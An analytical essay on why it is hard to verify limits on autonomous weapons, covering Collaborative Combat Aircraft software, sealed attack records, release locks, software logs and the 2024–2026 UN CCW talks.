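Some air defence crews have long been able to choose between human and automatic control. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, protects ships from incoming missiles at short range and can detect, track and shoot at them without an operator's command. The crew of a Patriot, a ground-based missile system, can also select an automatic mode.

The radar, the launcher and the ammunition are the same in either mode. Satellite photographs taken just before and just after the crew switched modes would look the same. An inspector at the console could confirm that an automatic mode existed, but the switch would show only which mode the crew was using during the visit.

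Ships have a strong legitimate reason to have an automatic mode, because a fast missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. A treaty that banned the capability would therefore take away a useful defence, while one that banned only certain uses of it would be very hard to verify by inspecting the equipment. Mechanics could remove the switch for an automatic mode, as they did the B-52H's nuclear code switch, but the software would remain, and a technician might be able to select the mode another way.

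### The onboard computer

A weapon can run software that selects targets from images only if it carries a fast enough processor or has a link to one. The processor, with its power supply and cooling, therefore bears more directly on selecting targets than a cockpit or an antenna does.

A fast processor also has many innocent uses, including radar processing, video compression and navigation when satellite signals are jammed. An inspector who found one would learn only that the weapon might be able to run target-finding software, not whether it did.

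The absence of a fast processor does not prove that a person chooses the targets either. A weapon could send its pictures to a computer on the ground, which could choose the target and send back a command. From the outside, this would look like remote operation, with a link and an operator's station, even though no person had chosen the target.

The computer on the aircraft can also be much smaller than the computers used in development, because running a trained program generally takes much less computing power than training it. The X-62A team trains the aircraft's AI agents with high-performance computing and simulation before flying them, according to an official quoted by AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory.

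#### Guidance modules on small drones

The guidance module that manufacturers and soldiers in Ukraine add to small attack drones is the strongest candidate for a physical sign of autonomy. The pilot of a drone without the module typically steers it by video until it hits, and jamming can break the link on the final approach. The module lets the pilot mark a target on the screen, then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

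The module is separate hardware connected to the camera and the flight controls. If no other computer on the drone can do the module's job, removing it removes the autonomous capability. This is about the closest equivalent in autonomous weapons to the B-1B's bulkhead, which physically kept cruise missiles out of the bay.

In this use, however, a person still chooses the target and the module only takes over the steering, so the drone does not yet meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Software that searched for vehicles and picked one itself could make the drone autonomous without any change to the module's hardware, provided the processor was fast enough. An inspector who found the module would not know what software was on it or what the owner might load the next day.

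The module is also easy to hide. It can fit inside the drone's body, and once the cover is off it looks much like any other small circuit board. A manufacturer could avoid a separate module by running the software on the drone's main computer. Soldiers can install modules close to the front shortly before a flight, so inspecting the factory would not show which drones will fly autonomously.

Small attack drones are also harder to inspect because they are cheap and plentiful, and most fly only once. Inspectors could look up each of the 76 active B-52Hs by its serial number, but if they examined a sample of drones, those drones might no longer exist by the time the inspectors finished their report.

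### Two autonomy programs in one flight

The clearest evidence that an aircraft's appearance does not reveal its software comes from the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Their prototypes are called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44.

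The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software separately. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that one set of programs flies the aircraft, while the mission autonomy software handles tactical tasks such as targeting and the use of weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this purchasing approach "software sold separately". The Air Force has chosen six suppliers and can buy licences from any of them over six years. All six must follow a common government standard so that the Air Force can move a program from one type of aircraft to another.

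The first flights with this software took place in February 2026:

- On 12 February the YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace.
- On 24 February the YFQ-44A flew with Hivemind, from Shield AI. Both companies told FlightGlobal that their software works on either aircraft.
- On 26 February Anduril announced that a YFQ-44A had used two programs in one flight. In Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), the company describes how the aircraft completed a series of tests under Hivemind, switched to Anduril's own Lattice and repeated them before landing.

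An observer could not have used any fixed external feature to tell which program was controlling the YFQ-44A, because the same aircraft was flying under a different program a few minutes later. General Atomics had also switched programs in flight on the MQ-20 in 2025. Hivemind has flown on more than 15 types of aircraft, including Shield AI's V-Bat drone, which has seen combat in Ukraine. Recognising an aircraft's type therefore does little to help an observer identify its software.

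These flights do not quite prove the point about autonomous weapons. Both programs on the YFQ-44A were autonomy programs, and neither company reported that the aircraft chose and attacked a target. The YFQ-42A test comes closer, because the operator turned on the autonomy mode from the console, but it was a test of flying and following commands. No aircraft on these flights switched from targets chosen by a person to targets it chose itself. Still, the mission software's jobs include targeting, so such a change would probably come as a software update.

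### What the change would cost

By American estimates, a B-1B needed about two weeks of work to carry cruise missiles, and a B-52H needed about $150,000 of work to regain its nuclear role. AFRL reports that the X-62A team can update the AI agents and fly them again "within hours" because a separate safety system protects the aircraft. The YFQ-44A carried both programs on board and switched between them in flight.

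Developing the software in the first place is slow and expensive. Shield AI and Collins have each worked on theirs for more than ten years, according to FlightGlobal. DARPA's programme took almost three years to move from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft, and a weapon that could reliably choose its own targets would need a lot of testing.

But the cost does not rise with the number of aircraft as it does for bombers. Restoring 30 B-52Hs costs about 30 times as much as restoring one, and the workshop cannot take them all at once. Once software works on one CCA, the Air Force can copy it to all the others of that type at very little cost. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 first-generation CCAs by 2032.

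A state could prepare for breakout by finishing its autonomous targeting software, testing it in simulators and keeping it off its aircraft until a crisis. Until then, every inspection would correctly find that the aircraft could not choose their own targets. The conversion could then take only hours, and no aircraft would be lined up outside a depot for satellites to photograph.

### The circuit that releases the weapon

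A release circuit that worked only when a person sent a command would be the most relevant sign that an aircraft was remotely operated, because software could choose a target but could not fire at it.

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to release a weapon, so the operator's command arrives as data, and a computer on the aircraft turns it into the electrical signals that prepare and release the missile. An autonomous program could use the same computer and wires. The presence of a computer that can release a weapon therefore does not show that an aircraft is autonomous, because a remotely operated aircraft could not fire without one.

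On the B-52H, mechanics could remove parts that only nuclear weapons needed. But if they cut the connection between the computer and the missiles on a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the aircraft could not fire at all, whether a person or the computer had chosen the target.

The difference between autonomous and remotely operated weapons can be small, as the Air Force's account of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft test shows. In mid-2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White said the tests confirmed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within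 pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and the CCA carries out the steps needed to shoot at it. But if the parameters are broad enough, the CCA would select the target. A pilot could tell it to attack one aircraft that both are tracking or, in principle, any aircraft that enters a certain area in the next 20 minutes. Nothing suggests that the Air Force intends the broader use, but an inspector could not rule it out by examining the missile, the wiring or the computer.

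At the end of November 2026, the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A had also fired an AIM-120, from an internal bay. The closed bay doors hide the missile, the connectors and the launcher, so an observer can see even less than on the YFQ-44A, which carries its weapons under its wings.

The table below treats each part as a possible sign that a person chooses the targets. "Undoing" means making the weapon autonomous despite that sign.

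| Possible sign of human control | Does it bear on the function? | Who can see it? | What would undoing it cost? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit or operator's station | Weakly; autonomous weapons may have one too | Satellites, unless the station is small or indoors | Nothing extra; it can stay in place | No |
| Radio link | Weakly; a person can use it but may not have to | Inspectors; satellites if the antenna is large | Nothing extra; it can stay in place | Perhaps, from a change in radio traffic |
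| Camera instead of an anti-radiation seeker | Less than it once did | Inspectors, or anyone with a good close photograph | A software update, if the processor is fast enough | No |
| No processor fast enough to find targets | Yes, unless a computer elsewhere does the work | Inspectors who open the weapon | A small circuit board | Only if they open the same weapon again |
| Release only on a human command | Yes | Inspectors with access to the wiring and the software | A software update | Only if they check the software again |

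From a distance, an observer can see little that shows whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. The two most important signs are inside the weapon, and one of them is partly software.

### Vaynman and Volpe on telling uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a more general explanation of why some technologies are hard to control. It considers the difference between military and civilian uses and argues that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it.

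Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It has four components: how different the military and civilian versions look, how differently states develop them, how differently states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more closely each side has to inspect the other to detect cheating.

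The other property is integration, which is high if a technology is cheap and has many uses across the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting such a technology is risky for the owner, because inspectors may learn about other weapons or commercial secrets. A nuclear plant is fairly isolated, so inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

If a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the parties need intrusive inspections but cannot risk allowing them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

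The test of the argument covered 24 technologies, some divided by period, for a total of 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification procedures.

Their main example is the failure of the US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes had anti-satellite capabilities. It also thought the necessary inspections might reveal too much.

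### How far the argument carries over

Vaynman and Volpe compare military technology with civilian technology. Autonomous and remotely operated weapons are both military, but the four components still apply well to them, and the weapons are hard to distinguish on all four. They can look identical and come from the same factory. An air force can keep them at the same base and may be able to convert one into the other in hours.

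Integration is probably high as well. The Air Force wants to be able to move mission software between types of aircraft, so an inspector who read the code on one type could learn how others fight. A Russian inspector who looked into a B-1B's weapons bay learned something about that bomber, but one who read a CCA's source code might learn how it evades missiles and which targets it attacks first, which could be useful against the whole fleet.

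Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence, for which they predict "insurmountable challenges". They expect any evidence of a military purpose to lie in source code that states will not want to disclose.

That prediction is stronger than their evidence supports. AI is not one of their 24 technologies, because they left out components and technologies that only improve other weapons. They argue that states had little to gain from limiting the excluded technologies, so the lack of agreements on them does not show that verification was the obstacle. The dead zone also contains few real tests. They list only three of its five cases, cyber weapons, drones and space technology, as failed attempts to agree on limits. They also say that technology alone does not determine the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the word "insurmountable".

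Vaynman and Volpe's cases show that distinguishability can change. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and more specialised, so American analysts could tell them apart. They rate drones, by contrast, as easy to distinguish until 2006 and hard afterwards, as commercial models spread. The Harpy, the Harop and the Mini Harpy also became harder to distinguish.

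Autonomous weapons might become more distinctive again if states began to deploy them differently, for example with fewer operators. If a country launched 500 drones at once with ten people to control them, an observer could reasonably suspect that people were not choosing each target. But the ten operators might have assigned the targets before launch, or might control the drones in turn. CCAs would also make the number of operators weaker evidence, since a fighter pilot could legitimately command several of them.

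The bomber treaties show a more important gap in the argument. States can create a visible difference where none exists, as the United States did by removing the fins from its converted B-52Hs, but Vaynman and Volpe mostly treat distinguishability as something that a technology has or lacks. A visible difference would not stop anyone from restoring the capability, though, and autonomy could be restored with a software update.

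For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest controlling behaviour instead of possession. States would watch how others used a weapon and respond to violations, accepting that the damage would already have occurred. This works reasonably well for a rule against destroying satellites, because the wreckage is evidence of a violation, but less well for a rule about who chooses the target. A Harpy and a Harop could leave much the same wreckage after destroying a radar, and an investigator would need the attacker's records to find out whether a person had chosen the target.

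## Proposals to build a checkable difference into autonomous weapons

The United States added fairings to its B-52Gs and removed connectors from its B-52Hs because Soviet and Russian observers could not otherwise have told the groups of bombers apart. States could similarly agree on a part that every remotely operated weapon must have. Researchers have proposed locks that only a person can open, sealed records of each attack, software inspections, and limits on things that are easy to count. No treaty has adopted any of these for autonomous weapons, and UN talks have left most of the checking to each state.

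### A lock between the computer and the missile

A hardware rule could require a lock in the release circuit, so that a software update alone could not let an uncrewed aircraft fire by itself. The lock would have its own small processor, with a fixed program that the aircraft's main computer could not rewrite, and would close the circuit only when it received a code from the operator's console. Without the code, the main computer could find a target and aim at it but could not fire.

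Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggest several parts of such a rule in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours a ban. Codes would identify the operator and the responsible commander. They might keep these codes in physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The treaty might also require an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" by the operator to start each attack, and another to select the target if the weapon offers several.

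An inspector could check the lock's seal and trace the wires to make sure none bypasses the lock. The host could also load a dummy missile and order a release without the key, and the order should have no effect.

To cheat on the aircraft, the owner would have to break the seal or run a wire around the lock, and an inspector might find either. Cheating would be easier on the ground, where a program could store the code and send it whenever the aircraft reported a target. The lock would open for any valid code, whether a person or a program sent it. This is the most serious objection to the lock. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, so they would also keep evidence of what the operator did.

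Armed forces would have the more practical objection that a lock needing a code at the last moment would make jamming more effective. The operator could instead send the code early, for example to authorize fire on one target for the next two minutes. But a simple lock cannot detect where the missile is aimed, so it could not limit the code to that target. If a code stayed valid for hours, the aircraft could fire at anything it found in that time, and the lock would no longer keep it from being autonomous.

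### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is a way to find out after an attack whether a person ordered it. It works as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, the identity codes and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A device at the console, the "glass box", stores a hash of the part of the record that leads up to and includes the order to attack. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The box also stores the time of the order.
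3. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to download the hashes and check that the boxes work.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

The box is "glass" because its hardware and software would be open to everyone. If the state changed a single bit of the video, the hash would no longer match. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, the chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The inspectors could not reconstruct the video from the hash. A leak of the organisation's database would still show how many attacks a state had made and when, because the times are stored with the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore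 slightly too optimistic when they conclude that a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish".

The two boxes can also be checked against each other. The order has to come before the shot, and the weapon's box has to contain the console's entry. Otherwise the state cannot show that a registered operator ordered the attack.

A hash protects a record only from the moment the box stores it, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to fake the evidence before then. It could have an operator press the button whenever a computer proposed a target. The record would be genuine, although an investigator might suspect an operator who approved 300 targets in an afternoon. Several governments have said that such nominal input is not enough, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge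 the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The recording of what the operator saw would help investigators apply this standard.

The scheme suits reusable aircraft better than single-use drones. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, which leaves only the entry at the console. If the state launched the drone without a registered console, there would be no entry, and investigators would have to work out from the wreckage whose drone it was.

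A more basic objection is that the records cover only the use of a weapon. A state could keep an autonomous mode ready on every drone and pass every check until it switched the mode on. Gubrud and Altmann accept that conversion could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". They reply that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing under autonomous control, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they also propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store remotely operated systems.

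This reply was stronger in 2013 than it is now. The US Air Force openly flies the X-62A and its Collaborative Combat Aircraft under autonomy software, and a treaty that allowed remotely operated weapons might well allow such flights. A foreign analyst who detected one of these flights would have trouble telling whether it also tested target selection, and developers could do much of that testing in a simulator.

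### Inspecting software and processors

Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and expected states to reject the attempt as too intrusive. Others have since looked for ways to inspect software. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) proposed mechanisms for checking compliance with AI arms control, out of concern that badly tested AI might control lethal autonomous weapons and other critical systems.

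By 2025 researchers were working on the same problem for international agreements on advanced AI in general. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers mutual verification, in which both sides examine the hardware and code they will rely on, and "verifiable confidential computing". Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, which can also issue a signed statement identifying the program.

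An inspector could get a signed hash of a drone's software from its processor and compare it with the hash that the two sides had recorded. The owner would have to extract the signing key from the chip to fake the signed hash. The owner might find it easier to hide a second computer in the drone and use it to choose targets.

A matching hash shows that the software has not changed, but not that the original software lacked an autonomous mode. Someone has to examine the code to find that out. This is difficult because a remotely operated drone may legitimately have a program that recognises vehicles and marks them on the operator's screen, and an autonomous drone could use the same program. The difference might be a few lines that determine whether the drone waits for the operator's answer.

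The owner would also want to keep the code secret, because transparency can reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war (Lamberth and Scharre 2023). A War on the Rocks article on AI agreements argues that limiting what inspectors see to protect such secrets can make the problem worse, because some doubt remains and domestic opponents can use it to demand more intrusive checks.

With confidential computing, inspectors could run agreed tests on the software without reading it. For example, they might feed it simulated pictures of tanks, with no operator connected, and see whether it sent a command to fire. This would only partly solve the problem, because a test finds only the behaviour it triggers. Software could pass thousands of tests and still contain an autonomous mode that a password unlocks.

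These methods are also easier to apply to a data centre than to a drone. Expensive monitoring equipment is worth installing in a data centre, which stays in one place and contains many valuable processors, but not on a cheap drone that flies only once.

### Limits on what inspectors can count

States could avoid the software problem by limiting something visible that affects how much harm autonomous weapons could do, such as their size, range, payload or number. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth discuss this approach in a 2022 report for CNAS, an American think tank. The bomber treaties used similar proxies, such as the 600 km range threshold for cruise missiles and the fixed number of warheads counted for each bomber.

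The most drastic proposal would ban all armed vehicles without a crew. Gubrud and Altmann thought inspectors could verify this fairly easily, because most such vehicles have no room for a person. An owner who wanted to cheat would have to hide whole vehicles rather than just a program. The ban would still miss aircraft like the X-62A, which has a cockpit but can fly under software control.

A milder version would limit the number of weapons. Suppose each side were allowed 500 armed uncrewed aircraft with two missiles each. Either side could secretly make all 500 autonomous, but they would still carry only 1,000 missiles. The limit would reduce what a state could gain by cheating, though it would not reveal the cheating.

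The main objection is that a proxy also restricts weapons the treaty is supposed to allow. The US Air Force, for example, would be unlikely to give up some of its planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft just because their software might change. The CNAS report cites Sean Watts's finding that weapons that provide a great military advantage have historically been hard to regulate.

Supporters of a limit could reply that START I also used crude counting rules and that both sides accepted them. The CNAS report points out that states have sometimes refrained from using particular weapons, or features of weapons, even in total war. But a numerical limit works only if inspectors can find most of the weapons. It could work for jets that need runways and hangars, but it is unlikely to work for small drones, which a factory can make by the thousand and an army can store in ordinary boxes.

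### A drone that changes overnight

Suppose two states agree to limit autonomous weapons but not drones that the owner declares "remotely operated only". One of them has 40 such drones, which are reusable and carry missiles. The two sides adapt New START's procedure for converted bombers:

1. The owner exhibits one drone. Inspectors see the console and the antenna, and watch an operator select a target.
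2. The two sides record the distinguishing features: the antenna, the connection to the console, the model of the processor and the absence of a second computer.
3. Some months later, inspectors arrive at short notice, choose three drones at random and find every feature as recorded.
4. The next day, a technician loads new software onto all 40 drones. They can now select and attack targets without an operator.

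The owner can make the drones autonomous without changing any of the features the two sides recorded, so a return visit would find the same antenna and the same processor. The procedure therefore fails when the features are recorded, even if the exhibition was honest and the random inspection accurate. The fins on the B-52H had the same weakness, but inspectors could also look for missing connectors on that aircraft.

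Recording a hash of the software as well would let inspectors detect a new version only if the owner had not reloaded the old one before they arrived. The warning that a host received under New START would leave plenty of time to reload a drone's software. More frequent inspections would not solve this as long as the owner could reverse the change faster than inspectors could travel.

A better option would be a log in sealed memory on each drone, which could record the hash of every program loaded and the time, with no way to delete an entry. Reloading the old software would then add another entry, and the record of the new version would remain.

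The benefit is easy to calculate. If the owner updates only four of the 40 drones and inspectors examine three at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (36 × 35 × 34) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 28 per cent

Because the entries stay in the log, the chance of detection rises to about 86 per cent after six such visits, even if the owner restored the old software long before. Without the log, it would stay at zero. If the owner updated all 40 drones, as air forces often do when they change software, inspectors would find an entry on the first drone they examined.

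However, the log records only that the software has changed, and honest owners change software often. Inspectors could not investigate every update, and owners would not want to explain them all.

The release lock helps with this. Its program is small and should almost never change, so inspectors could treat any change to it as suspicious. The owner could update the rest of the software freely, because none of it could fire a missile without a code. The table compares the possible features:

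| Recorded feature | Would the owner have to change it? | Would the next inspection show the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna and console | No | No |
| Processor, and no second computer | Not if the processor is fast enough | No |
| Hash of the software | Yes | Not if the owner reloads the old version first |
| Log of every program loaded | Yes; each update adds an entry | Yes, but most updates are innocent |
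| Separate release lock | Yes, unless a program on the ground sends the codes | Yes, if the owner has altered or bypassed it |

Combining a lock with a log would repair most of the procedure, and Gubrud and Altmann's records would make it riskier to automate the codes on the ground. But the owner could still cut the locks out of all 40 drones at the start of a war. Mechanics might need an hour or two for each, and the other side would learn of it only at the next inspection, if there was one. The repaired procedure would be fairly good at exposing past cheating but poor at giving warning, much like the inspections of the converted B-52Hs.

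### Verification in the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 has no provision for international inspections. Under it, each state should test its own weapons and review whether they are lawful, and the text encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily. States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. If a change significantly affects how an autonomous weapon selects targets, the state should review the weapon again. If this text applied to the update in the drone example, the owner's lawyers would examine the update, and the owner would not have to tell any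 other state about it.

The text also gives inspectors little to distinguish, because it does not ban autonomous weapons as a class. It prohibits the use of those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. A state would therefore not need to declare a drone "remotely operated only". Under the text, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of its targets, which answers a question that the Collaborative Combat Aircraft raised.

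A July 2026 draft would have given verification a better starting point. It required lethal autonomous weapons systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability means being able to reconstruct how an attack came about, which is roughly what sealed records would allow. The ICRC wanted to keep this requirement and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it did not propose inspections.

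The group then weakened the draft in its last week. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing because some delegations objected that the word "shall" implied a treaty, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Under a clause on the same subject in the December text, states were not to make, stockpile or transfer LAWS that could not comply with humanitarian law. The bomber treaties limited what a state owned, which inspectors could check in peacetime, whereas a rule that covers only use leaves them little to check until after an attack.

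The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report no longer refers to traceability, explainability, predictability or reliability, or to design and development. The article blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The chair's later summary of the report for the committee preparing the review conference, published in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but not verification.

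The review conference in November did not fill the gap, although a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

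Governments argued mainly about whether to have binding rules, so few of their positions deal directly with verification. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) is an exception. It objects that nobody can verify national measures and calls compliance and verification provisions "key ingredients" of binding rules, but it does not explain how verification would work.

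Other governments' positions would make a common hardware rule more or less likely:

- Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and told the preparatory committee that each state should decide on its own forms of human control. This is hard to reconcile with a lock that every state would have to install.
- The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. At least six countries received formal approaches from Washington to support its position on the September draft, according to the journalist Le Poidevin, who lists Russia, India and Turkey among its supporters.
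- Turkey opposes a binding instrument and told the expert group that the text should not require constant direct human control, a United Nations transcript shows. A code for every shot might be compatible with this, but a permanent operator link would not.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches", which is an argument for common rules, though not necessarily for inspections.
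- China supports developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that all parties could accept.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Under the consensus rule, any party could still block a verification clause in 2027 or 2028. Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Such a treaty could include stricter checks, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
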